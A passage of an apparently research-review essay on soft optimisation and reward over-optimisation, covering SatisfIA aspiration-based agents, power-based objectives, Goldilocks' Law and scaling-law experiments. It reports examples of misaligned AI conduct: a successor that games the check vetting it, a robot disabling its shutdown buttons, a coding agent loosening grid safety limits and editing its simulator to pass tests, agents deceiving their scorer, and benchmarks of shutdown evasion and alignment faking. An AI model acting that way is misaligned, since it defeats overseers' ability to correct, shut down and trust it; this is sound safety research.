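Perhaps nobody needs such a proof yet. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (2024) observed that language models didn't yet seem to fail because of reflective instability, and that AI might be able to take over alignment research before they started to. But coding agents now edit their own code, so designers can't count on agents having no opportunity to change themselves.

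Researchers call a set of properties "tiling" if agents that have them will only make changes that preserve them. Demski's *Seeking Collaborators* (2024) describes the search for tiling results as largely a search for conditions under which an agent can trust itself. One kind of theorem shows that an agent sees no benefit in modifying itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* extends this to agents that predict their own future choices imperfectly, and finds that the prediction error carries over to the result without growing.

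That would reassure us about a maximiser, but it isn't enough for a satisficer, which may take a step it doesn't prefer. For a soft agent, the proof must show that the agent rejects every successor that optimises too hard, or that its chances of accepting one add up to a small total over its lifetime. It must also cover helpers and tools as well as rewrites, and the successors of successors.

A softly optimising agent also has to stay that way in unusual conditions. In the discussion of *Recursive Quantilizers II*, one commenter points out that a safety property is no use if it fails when a pandemic arrives. The commenter would settle for an agent that goes back to a safe baseline policy outside a list of approved situations, with the list growing over time. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) prove that near-optimal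 agents take no longer to shut down after a small change in their environment. But they also find natural cases where an arbitrarily small change can produce an agent that never shuts down. Their theorems don't cover an agent that changes itself.

*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves that if a successor's behaviour can depend on the check used to vet it, no program that always gives an answer can accept all the good successors and reject all the bad ones. For example, a successor could run the check on itself, then maximise if it passes and stay soft if it fails. The check would be wrong whether it accepted or rejected this successor.

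A check on successors can be safe even if it rejects some good ones. Approving only exact copies would be enough, though it would also rule out all improvement. But the agent must also be unable to change the check. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) warns that an agent that controls which edits it accepts can keep performing well while later correction loses its effect. A satisficer would accept removing the check as long as the result still met its threshold.

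## Can an agent aim for a target instead of for as much as possible?

A satisficer may turn itself into a maximiser because its threshold is only a minimum, which a maximiser would also meet. Designers could instead give the agent a target that it tries to meet but not exceed. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, leads a project called SatisfIA that designs such agents. *Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024), a series of online posts, describes the work.

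### A target for an average

The agent tracks a quantity, such as the number of apples in a house, and the design does not assume that more is better. *Formal framework, basic algorithm* (Heitzig, Dima and Fischer, 2024) gives global temperature and a client's body mass as examples, since both can be too high or too low. The total is the sum of all changes in the quantity during one task. The agent's target, or aspiration, is a number that the *expected* total should equal.

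Bostrom's AI with a goal of making exactly one million paperclips maximised its probability of hitting that number, so it could always gain a little by recounting. An agent with an aspiration only needs a plan whose average outcome matches its target, so it gains nothing by recounting once it has such a plan.

An agent can easily achieve a target expected total, E. If L and H are the lowest and highest expected totals it can bring about, it can toss a weighted coin at the start, maximise the total with probability (E − L)/(H − L), and minimise it otherwise. But Heitzig, Dima and Fischer point out that this would be catastrophic for safety. An agent that had to restore the pre-industrial climate by targeting its temperature might choose at random between causing an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. Their algorithm is meant to achieve the same expected total by less extreme means.

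### The algorithm

The agent needs a world model that gives the probability of each possible result of each action. Before acting, it works backwards from the end of the task and calculates the highest expected total it could still get from every state s and action a:

high(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [change in the quantity + high(s′)]

high(s) = the largest high(s, a) over all actions a

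It calculates low(s, a) and low(s) the same way, but takes the smallest value in the second line. Both are zero once the task is over. The agent can achieve any expected total between low and high.

At each step, the agent has a target E for the rest of the task and does the following:

1. It gives each action a target of its own. This is E if E lies in the action's range, and otherwise the nearest end of that range.
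2. It picks one action whose target E⁻ is at most E, and one whose target E⁺ is at least E.
3. It takes the second action with probability p = (E − E⁻)/(E⁺ − E⁻), and otherwise the first. If both targets equal E, any probability will do.
4. It sees which state the action leads to.
5. It sets a new target that lies as far up the new state's range as the old one lay up the action's range.

### Two steps of shopping

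Heitzig, Dima and Fischer illustrate this with a household robot that goes out for apples. At the market, it can buy one or two packs of three, so the range there is 3 to 6 apples. At home, it has three options. The last column shows each action's target when the robot is asked to bring back 2.5 apples on average.

| Action at home | Chance of reaching the market | Attainable range | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
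| Walk | 100% | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2/3 | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay | 0% | 0 to 0 | 0 |

Suppose the robot picks "stay" and "walk" in step 2. It then walks with probability (2.5 − 0)/(3 − 0) = 5/6. At the market its target is 3, so it buys one pack. The average is 5/6 × 3 = 2.5.

If the robot picks "stay" and "bus" instead, it takes the bus for certain, because the bus's target is exactly 2.5. That target lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the bus arrives in time, the new target lies a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, at 3.75. The robot then buys two packs with probability (3.75 − 3)/(6 − 3) = 1/4. If the bus is late, it goes home with nothing. The average is 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5, so the higher target at the market makes up for the days when the bus is late.

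The table compares these two policies with the weighted coin. All three average 2.5 apples.

| Policy | No apples | Three apples | Six apples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay or walk | 16.7% | 83.3% | 0% |
| Take the bus | 33.3% | 50% | 16.7% |
| Maximise or minimise from the start | 58.3% | 0% | 41.7% |

The proof that the agent always meets its target on average also works backwards. Suppose the agent will meet its later targets on average. Step 5 moves every target in proportion, so averaging the new targets over the possible next states gives the action's target. In step 3, the agent chooses p so that the two actions' targets average to E, so it also meets its present target on average.

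Aiming for a target works only if the target is attainable and the agent's world model is correct. If the bus really gets through only half the time, the robot that takes it brings home 1.875 apples on average instead of 2.5.

Step 1 can also bring back extreme behaviour. When E lies outside an action's range, the action's target moves to one end of the range, and an agent that takes the action must minimise or maximise from then on. For example, the robot that walks to the market has to buy as few apples as it can. Heitzig, Dima and Fischer suggest calculating the ranges from two more moderate policies instead of the maximiser's and the minimiser's.

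The agent could also avoid the ends by setting each action's target in proportion, as in step 5, but this makes the total vary more. Suppose it can buy zero or one apple on each of two days and wants a total of one. With proportional targets, it tosses a coin each day to decide whether to buy, so half the time it ends up with none or two. With the original step 1, it always gets exactly one.

### Several quantities at once

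Few real tasks can be described by a single number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer et al., 2024) replaces the single target with a set of acceptable averages for several quantities. For example, "Buy ten apples or oranges for at most one euro each" defines such a set for apples, oranges and euros.

Suppose an agent tracks apples bought and euros spent. It can do nothing, buy six apples at a supermarket for €6, or buy six at an orchard for €3. On a graph of apples against euros, these three policies are the corners of a triangle, and the agent can reach any average inside it by choosing among them at random. To average three apples for €2, it does nothing half the time, goes to the supermarket a sixth of the time, and goes to the orchard a third of the time. It can't average three apples for €1 with any mix of these policies,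 because that point lies outside the triangle.

With d quantities, the algorithm uses d + 1 such reference policies. The set of attainable averages may have a complicated shape, so the agent tracks only a simpler shape whose corners are these policies' averages. At each step, it picks one action freely and one more in the direction of each corner. For each action, it shifts the target set, and shrinks it if necessary, to fit what that action can achieve. Then it finds probabilities for these actions that keep the overall average inside the target set while making the freely chosen action as likely as possible.

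The preparation time grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, which is fast for a planning algorithm. But someone still has to list the states, which is as much of a problem here as in quantilal control. Dima and colleagues say that learning could replace the listing, and report promising results from preliminary experiments with one quantity.

A target set can also limit the probabilities of particular events. Designers might require at least a 95% chance that a car gets painted and at most a 0.1% chance that anybody gets hurt. They could also limit the chance that the operators lose the ability to switch the agent off. Such a limit addresses power-seeking directly, but only for events that the designers think to list and the world model can detect.

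### Choosing among acceptable policies

A maximising goal usually leaves only one acceptable policy, or a few that are much alike. An aspiration leaves many. In the shopping example, let w and b be the probabilities of walking and of taking the bus, and x the probability of buying two packs. The expected total is

(w + 2b/3) × (3 + 3x).

Only w = 1 and x = 1 gives the maximum of 6. The combinations that give 2.5 form a surface in the three-dimensional space of policies, and those that give between 2 and 3 fill a solid region. Heitzig extended the algorithm to ranges like this because a policy that hits an exact average still has to be very precise.

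Some of the acceptable policies may be dangerous. Suppose an agent should have a 95% chance of ending up with a pink car. It could choose at random between seizing a continent's industry, with 95% probability, and doing nothing. Seizing the industry makes success almost certain, so the overall chance of success is about 95%. Armstrong's agent also met its target on average, by tossing a coin between running a maximiser and doing nothing.

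The SatisfIA researchers therefore want the agent to use explicit safety criteria when it picks its candidate actions. One of these is "disordering potential", which measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried:

H(s, a) = average over next states s′ of [−ln P(s′ | s, a) + H(s′)]

H(s) = ln Σ exp(H(s, a)), summed over all actions a.

Here P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and H is zero at the end of the task. In the shopping example, staying at home scores 0, walking scores ln 2 ≈ 0.69, and taking the bus scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10. An agent that prefers low scores would rather mix staying and walking than take the bus.

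Dima and colleagues relate this criterion loosely to power-seeking, since an agent with many options can usually cause more disorder. But the formula includes every source of unpredictability, including other people. Taking the bus scores higher than walking because the bus may be late, even though it gives the robot less control. If a neighbour chooses freely between two roads every evening, an agent seeking a low score would have a reason to close one permanently.

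Another criterion is how far the agent departs from a default policy, which it might learn by watching people do similar tasks. This again relies on ordinary behaviour for protection, and it brings back the difficulties of doing so.

### Whether Turner's theorem applies

A commenter on the series suggested that Turner's power-seeking result applied to these agents too. Turner had written that no clever scheme based on expected utility avoids the tendency to seek power. Heitzig replied that this seemed to rest on a counting argument that probably assumed the agent chose uniformly at random among policies. The SatisfIA agents choose by safety criteria, so Heitzig did not see how the result applied to them.

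Heitzig's conclusion holds, but the diagnosis is not quite right. Turner and Tadepalli's general theorem covers every EU-determined rule, whether or not it chooses uniformly. A rule that also weighs disordering potential falls outside the theorem because it is not EU-determined. Swapping the values of two outcomes does not change their disordering potential, so the agent need not swap its choices.

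The three-ending Pac-Man game shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an agent needs an average value between 4 and 6 and may mix endings to get it. The table gives its probability of survival if its safety criterion favours death as strongly as the target allows, and if the criterion favours survival. The first column of results gives the same probability for the EU-determined agent that picks the ending whose value is closest to 5. Each row covers two of the six variants.

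| Value of death | Ending closest to 5 | Target 4 to 6, criterion favours death | Target 4 to 6, criterion favours survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 40% | 100% |
| 5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 0 | 100% | 40% | 100% |

For example, when death is worth 10, the agent can average 6 by dying 60% of the time and taking the worthless fruit otherwise. In all six variants, this criterion makes death more likely than survival, while the opposite criterion makes survival certain with the same target.

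### The burden on the safety criteria

The target therefore does little to make this agent safe, and its safety depends almost entirely on the criterion. In the same discussion, Heitzig described aspirations as potentially necessary for safety but not a complete plan.

Good criteria are hard to write, even for simple tasks. In one of Heitzig's examples, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples, and each day it can pick or eat up to six. Two a day would be enough. Heitzig tried two criteria that were supposed to prevent extreme actions:

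- The first keeps the remaining target near the middle of what is still attainable. The agent picks six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then does nothing.
- The second keeps each day's change small. The agent does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and has to pick six on each of the last two.

An agent that adds the two criteria together still picks six apples on the first day. The criteria fail because they account for only one step ahead. Disordering potential accounts for later steps too, which is one reason its formula is more complicated.

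A list of criteria may also leave something out, and an agent that minimised its score on an incomplete list would be optimising a flawed proxy again. Dima and colleagues therefore recommend a soft choice here too. The agent picks candidate actions with probability proportional to

exp(−β × weighted sum of the safety scores),

where a larger β makes it stricter. This is a Boltzmann rule for safety, so a large number of dangerous actions can together outweigh a few safe ones, even if each is unlikely.

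The commenter's main objection was that an agent can threaten people without maximising anything. If it has to make a few trillion paperclips and people would shut it down for trying, its surest plan may be to get rid of them. Heitzig agreed that conflicting goals are a serious problem and said the system should reject such a task. For the most powerful systems, a human jury might have to approve each plan. A jury could probably judge "make a thousand paperclips" more easily than "make as many as possible", but it would need to understand the plan as well as the target.

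Jacobs, Heitzig and colleagues (2024) explain in *Informal introduction* that the approach also requires a decision algorithm that is written by hand and kept separate from the world model. This rules out a single large neural network that learns its own policy. The agent might also get somebody else to maximise on its behalf. They consider that problem beyond the scope of the project.

### Softly maximising human power

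Heitzig later tried almost the opposite design, which has an objective to increase and relies on that objective for most of its safety. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose an AI that tries to make people more powerful. It does not need to know what anyone wants. It considers many goals g that a person might have, estimates the probability V(g) that the person would achieve each one, and measures the person's power in bits:

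power = log₂ Σ V(g)², summed over all goals g.

A person who can with certainty achieve any one of eight goals has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of power. If each attempt succeeds only half the time, this falls to log₂ (8 × ¼) = 1 bit. The objective combines everybody's power, now and later, and gives the most weight to those who have least. At any one moment, taking away one person's last choice between two options outweighs any gain to someone who already has such a choice.

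Heitzig and Potham tested a simple version in a small grid world where a locked door stood between a person and their goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without being told the person's goal.

They also describe how such a robot could gain power inadvertently. It opens a series of boxes, each containing switches that control parts of the world. Fewer than half the switches have labels that people can read. The robot gives people the switches with readable labels and keeps the rest, because people can't use them and handing them over would delay the next box. If each box holds ten switches, four of them with readable labels, then after five boxes people control 20 and the robot controls 30. The robot doesn't use its switches at first, but it will flip them if it has to do so to get the next box.

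Shutdown raises a similar problem. Suppose the robot decides whether its pause button and its destroy button work. Heitzig and Potham calculate that, if the robot fully maximises its objective, it will usually enable only the pause button, because a destroyed robot can't help anyone. If it considers itself very useful to people, it may disable both. It disables a button for the usual instrumental reason, even though its objective is other people's power.

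### Mistakes caused by softness

Heitzig and Potham's robot normally chooses softly, in case the measure of power misses something important. Its long-run scores Q(a) are always negative, and it picks each action with probability proportional to

(−Q(a))^(−β).

A higher β means harder optimisation. In the grid world, β was 5, so an action with a score of −2 was only 1/32 as likely as one with a score of −1.

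This rule gives every action a nonzero probability. If some of the switches destroy the world, the robot has some chance of flipping one whenever it can. Suppose it repeatedly chooses between a harmless action that scores −1 and a destructive one that scores −10, and the scores stay the same. The chance of disaster is then as follows.

| β | Chance per choice | Chance over 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
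| 2 | 1% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 0.0001% |

Raising β reduces these mistakes, but it also makes the robot exploit any error in the measure of power more thoroughly. The robot can account for its own future mistakes. If each new box contains a larger share of destructive switches, at some point it does better to leave the next one closed. A softer robot reaches that point sooner, but is also more likely to open the box anyway by mistake. Heitzig and Potham suggest that the robot should plan as if it will choose very softly, so that it avoids dangerous switches, and then choose less softly when it acts.

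The Boltzmann rule has the same problem, but satisficers and quantilisers can exclude an action completely. Heitzig suggests filtering out actions with poor safety scores before the aspiration-based agents choose at random. This could reduce the chance of flipping a destructive switch to zero, but only if flipping it gets a poor safety score.

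## How much optimisation is too much?

Heitzig and Potham's robot makes dangerous mistakes if it chooses too softly, and exploits errors in its objective if it optimises too hard. The same trade-off can arise for any agent with a flawed objective, including one whose designers limit its abilities instead of softening its decision rule. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves that under certain conditions some amount of optimisation is better than both none and the maximum, but the proof doesn't include a method for finding that amount.

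### Two useless agents

Marklund and colleagues study objectives that score only outcomes, which they call consequentialist. Such objectives are attractive because a designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. But they also leave the agent free to use methods nobody would accept. The results don't cover objectives that score the actions themselves, such as by how closely they match what a person would do.

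In their model, the true value of an outcome lies between −1 and 1. The agent knows its environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy score. To define a catastrophe, they compare this agent with two others, both useless to the designers:

- One follows an uninformed policy, which contains no information about the environment or about what the designers want. The best average true value that such a policy can reach is the *contemporary value*, V₀.
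- The other knows its environment but maximises an uninformed objective, which contains no information about what the designers want. The best average true value that it can reach is the *primordial value*, V₁.

A humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network will probably fall over and lie there, doing no good but little harm. A superintelligent robot that uses an untrained network to score its camera images, and does everything it can to raise that score, may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. Pac-Man shows the same difference between pressing buttons at random and travelling skilfully to a random destination. Marklund and colleagues therefore expect V₀ to be well above V₁, and V₁ to be close to zero.

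They call performance catastrophic if its average true value falls below a threshold V†. The threshold can lie anywhere between V₁ + σ/2 and V₀, where σ is the standard deviation of the true value the second agent gets. A catastrophe in this sense need not be the end of humanity, only a result worse than the designers would get from an agent that does nothing useful.

Their main example is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on having few outages and passing regular simulation tests. If the agent is useless, staff run the grid as before. If it is very capable, it finds ways to raise its score that make the grid less safe. Most outages are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety limit. The agent loosens the limits to reduce outages, then edits the simulator so that the software still passes. Its score improves,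 but the risk of a huge blackout grows. The designers could correct this flaw once they knew about it, but there are too many possible flaws to list in advance.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Their first theorem gives a minimum for the information that a safe proxy must contain about the true objective:

information ≥ (1/p) × KL(V† ‖ V₁ + σ/2).

The information is measured in bits and can't exceed the length of a fixed-length message from which the agent builds its proxy. KL is the divergence, also in bits, between two weighted coins that land heads with probabilities V† and V₁ + σ/2.

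For each outcome, we calculate the probability that a capable agent could bring it about, averaged over the environments the agent might face. The remaining term, p, is the highest of these averages.

A simple case shows where 1/p comes from. Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is good and the rest are bad. The outcomes are divided at random into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The designers must fix the proxy before they know which one. The agent will then take the attainable outcome with the highest proxy score. To be safe whichever group is attainable, the proxy must rank a good outcome first in every group. Identifying a good outcome in one group takes log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, so a million groups take about 10 million bits.

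The table applies the theorem with a threshold of V† = 0.5.

| V₁ + σ/2 | KL factor | Minimum information if p is one in a million | Minimum information if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.0 bits | 4 million bits | 4 billion bits |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 9.0 bits | 9 million bits | 9 billion bits |
| 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | 165 bits | 165 million bits | 165 billion bits |

A person's judgement about which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit of information. Four billion bits would take at least four billion comparisons, far more than developers could collect by hand. But four billion bits is only half a gigabyte, and large language models learn from much more text than that. Whether the requirement is too demanding depends on where the information can come from and on the values of p and V₁.

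Marklund and colleagues give much larger numbers, though these are illustrative rather than measured. They suggest that describing one outcome for the coding agent might take terabytes, and that a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of outcomes. For the KL factor alone to reach one terabyte in the table, V₁ + σ/2 would have to be about 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Such a small value is conceivable because each outcome is a long record of everything the agent observes, and most possible records are meaningless.

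### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning that one blackout is bad tells you nothing about any other. Human preferences are far more regular. Marklund and colleagues respond with a second theorem, which groups outcomes into clusters. Outcomes in the same cluster have the same value, but the values of different clusters are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that p now measures how easily an agent can reach a cluster.

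They argue that this makes little difference if the environment is deterministic and all outcomes in a cluster are attainable in exactly the same circumstances. That seems too strict, because "the lights stay on and the staff remain in charge" covers a vast number of outcomes, and a capable agent could nearly always reach one of them. If they are all about equally good, p is close to 1, and the minimum in the first row of the table falls from billions of bits to four. A low minimum doesn't prove that a short objective would be safe, but the theorem would no longer rule out a short, safe objective.

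The designers must also fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. In practice, they could watch the agent and correct it, or the agent could ask them about outcomes it was unsure of. It might also infer what they want from its observations. Marklund and colleagues consider this a promising way to keep more of the agent's abilities, but do not establish when it would prevent a catastrophe.

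Finally, the theorem is about an agent that maximises its proxy exactly. Developers usually stop training and release a model that no longer changes, which isn't explicitly maximising anything, though it may behave as if it were. Marklund and colleagues also list this case as an open problem, so their result doesn't directly cover most current AI systems.

### A useful amount exists

The third theorem, which they call Goldilocks' Law, limits the agent. Let P₀ be an even distribution over the best uninformed policies. The agent then chooses policy π with probability proportional to

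P₀(π) · exp(λ × expected proxy score of π),

where λ is the optimisation pressure. At λ = 0, the agent ignores its proxy, and as λ grows it approaches a maximiser over those policies. This is the distribution that training with a KL penalty aims for, with 1/λ as the weight of the penalty.

According to the theorem, for any positive limit on the information a proxy contains, some proxy within that limit and some λ together give an average true value above V₀. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out.

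We can see why by looking at very small values of λ. The average true value is then approximately

V₀ + λ × (covariance of the proxy score and the true value),

where the covariance is taken over the policies in P₀ and averaged over what the agent might face. If the proxy is even slightly informative about these policies, a little pressure helps. The proxy's worst errors may concern policies so rare that they hardly matter until λ is larger.

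The earlier example with exploits behaves this way. In that example, 90% of plans score 2, 9.9% score 8, and 0.1% are exploits that score 10 but have a true value of −90. The table starts from this distribution instead of P₀.

| λ | Exploits chosen | Average proxy score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.9% | 6.2 | 4.3 |
| 1 | 6.8% | 8.0 | 1.2 |
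| 2 | 36% | 8.7 | −26.8 |
| 5 | 99.6% | 10.0 | −89.6 |

The best λ is about 0.5. Doubling it loses more true value than the optimisation had gained, although the proxy score keeps rising. The kind of limit matters as well as its strength. On the same plans, the quantiliser with q = 0.1 had an average true value of 7.0, because it discarded the mediocre plans without favouring exploits over good ones.

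Goldilocks' Law guarantees that a suitable proxy and λ exist, but not that the designers' own proxy is suitable. It also doesn't give the size of the gain or a way to choose λ. If the proxy is negatively correlated with the true value, even a little optimisation pressure does harm.

In the theorem, λ is part of a softer decision rule, although Marklund and colleagues describe it as a limit on the agent's capabilities. The agent still knows its environment perfectly but acts less strongly on what it knows. They suggest that developers limit capabilities in practice by keeping a model close to a base policy or by stopping its training early.

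### Can designers find the limit in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that they can't. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.) Their argument has four main steps:

1. Training never produces a model that satisfies its objective perfectly. The best solution may lie outside what the model can represent, the training data are only a sample, and the algorithm stops before it finds the optimum.
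2. The objective itself never captures exactly what the developers want.
3. The effect of strong optimisation depends on how often the gap between the proxy and the true goal is extremely large, compared with how often the true goal itself takes extreme values.
4. Nobody can write the true goal down as a formula, so nobody can know how often extremely large gaps occur.

They conclude that developers can't tell beforehand when further optimisation will start to do harm.

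For step 3, Maier and colleagues rely on other mathematicians' theorems about particular families of probability distributions. As in Kwa and colleagues' result, optimisation becomes useless if extreme gaps are common enough. If they are even more common, optimisation becomes harmful, and in the worst case the true value falls without limit. Maier and colleagues consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because a proxy leaves out so much that people care about. They don't prove that it is the default.

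Step 4 is more open to dispute. People who can't write their goal as a formula can often still judge an outcome, so they can measure the gap on a sample of outcomes. But a sample of ordinary behaviour can easily miss rare exploits like those above. The argument is therefore fairly convincing when developers have to choose a limit before they begin.

They are in a better position if they can raise the pressure gradually and check the results. If they examined 100 of the agent's chosen plans at each level, they would find at least one exploit 42% of the time at λ = 0.25, 85% at λ = 0.5 and almost always at λ = 1. They would therefore probably notice the problem before the average result fell below that of ordinary behaviour.

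This depends on the developers recognising exploits, and on no single exploit being a disaster. Maier and colleagues doubt that either will remain true. They expect capable agents to acquire instrumental goals, such as avoiding modification, and to work against human oversight before people notice anything wrong. This prediction has the same difficulties as other predictions of power-seeking from general arguments, but if it is correct, checking along the way could come too late.

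The proposed remedy is a "principled limit" on optimisation. Developers could stop training early enough to leave a safety margin, or use a model too small to optimise beyond a certain point. But they can't work out how large the margin must be if nobody knows where the breaking point is, so the argument supports stopping sooner without establishing when.

### Measuring the rise and fall

Researchers can measure how much optimisation is too much in an experiment if they have something to use as the true reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), a paper from OpenAI, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgements would have cost too much. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of the comparisons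 to train smaller proxy models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the score the gold model gave its answers.

The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the original language model. The gold gain closely followed

d · (a − b · d) for best-of-n sampling, and

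d · (a − b · ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. The researchers chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

The formulas also show how quickly the benefit disappears. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b, where the divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked at 100 draws, for example, it would take about 5 million draws to lose all of it, provided that the formula held that far. For reinforcement learning, the gain returns to zero when the divergence is e² ≈ 7.4 times its value at the peak.

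Ordinary random error can't explain the fall. If the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, then

expected gold gain = proxy gain × (gold variance)/(gold variance + noise variance).

With equal variances, half of every improvement in the proxy score is real, so the gold score never falls. Gao and colleagues think that when the gold score does fall, it is mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer helps.

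Larger proxies gave higher peaks. A larger language model gained less from optimisation but peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one. This is mildly reassuring, since it suggests that a more capable model doesn't necessarily have a lower safe limit. But the researchers tried only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, and both models were far weaker than current ones.

Developers also can't apply one method's limit to another. Reinforcement learning needed much more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so a divergence that is safe for reinforcement learning could be excessive for best-of-n. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning had the same effect on the gold score as stopping earlier.

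Gao and colleagues warn against extrapolating their curves to models that can deliberately manipulate a proxy, because the models they tested were too weak to do so. The gold model is only a stand-in for people, and the experiment can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with human judges.

The pattern also appears outside that experiment. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Its measure of quality was how often GPT-4 preferred the model's answers. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports over-optimisation in these methods, in reinforcement learning from human feedback and in best-of-n selection.

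### Setting the limit from the amount of data

A more recent experiment comes closer to telling developers where to stop. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the useful amount of optimisation depends on the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. In their model, the true rewards of different answers are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviation s. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the average gain can't exceed

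s · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here p is the probability that a given answer is relevant to a new question. Once K exceeds the logarithm, a larger budget can't raise this maximum, and the agent risks exploiting errors in the proxy. The developers should therefore let K grow roughly as ln(pM), so that each doubling of the data adds one bit to the budget.

More data raises the maximum gain only slowly. With p = 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The useful budget also depends on p, which developers may not know. With 300,000 comparisons, the budget is about 13.3 nats if p = 1, but 6.4 nats if p is one in 1,000.

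To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 comparisons, then generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions. For each proxy, they found the number of draws that gave the highest gold score. This number grew with the data almost exactly as √(ln M) predicts. For the smallest proxy, the formula explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57% for growth in proportion to M. But growth in proportion to ln M explained 99.0%, so the experiment barely distinguishes √(ln M) from ln M.

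This partly answers Maier and colleagues, because developers know how many comparisons they have collected. But it assumes that true rewards are normally distributed. In the model, answers outside the data are no worse on average than a random answer, and there are no rare disasters for strong optimisation to find. The formula can help developers avoid wasting effort on optimising a proxy past the point where it helps, but it gives them much less reason to think that a powerful agent is safe below that limit.

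### Instrumental behaviour during training

Giving worse answers is different from trying to avoid shutdown or gain resources. Turner and Tadepalli wrote in 2022 that trained agents could not yet pursue such subgoals. That is out of date, because the evaluator METR and Redwood Research found OpenAI agents coordinating for days to deceive the system that scored them. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises their investigation.

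*Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines whether reinforcement learning makes language models more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Its benchmark, InstrumentalEval, has 76 tasks in six categories: evading shutdown, hacking computer systems, self-replication, hiding unwanted behaviour, appearing aligned for strategic reasons, and deception. In one task, the model manages a project and must tell its boss that a team member is ill. According to the prompt, the boss will be angry, cares only about results and may replace the model.

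*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) used the same tasks to follow one model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, through its training. This is an open model with 7 billion parameters, and its developers released copies from many stages of training. It first learned to imitate example answers, then trained on preferences between answers, and finally underwent reinforcement learning on problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and code. GPT-4o scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.5 counted as instrumental behaviour.

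| Stage of training | Instrumental responses | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| Preference training | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 50 | 38.2% | 27.6–50.0% |
| Step 175 | 34.2% | 23.7–44.7% |
| Step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Step 275 | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 13.2–31.6% |
| Step 1,375 | 17.1% | 9.2–25.0% |
| Final model | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

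More reinforcement learning did not steadily increase instrumental behaviour. Most of the early rise came during preference training, before reinforcement learning began. The peak at step 200 may be partly due to chance, since the rates just before and after it were much lower. The later fall is clearer, because between the imitation stage and the final model, instrumental responses disappeared on 13 tasks and appeared on only 3. In a 32-billion-parameter version, the rate fell from 35.5% after imitation to 22.4% in the final model, although Alparslan and colleagues did not test the stages in between.

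One possible explanation is that a reward for correct mathematics gives a model little reason to avoid shutdown or gather resources. If so, what developers reward matters at least as much as how long they train a model. An agent rewarded for running a business for a year might develop quite differently.

The measurements are also uncertain. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the same responses, it agreed with GPT-4o only 69% of the time on average, and 55% at the peak. Responses were limited to 1,024 tokens, so a model that had learned to write longer reasoning might reach the limit before describing a plan. The benchmark records what a model writes, and a model may stop writing about deception without becoming less likely to deceive.

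### Holding a level

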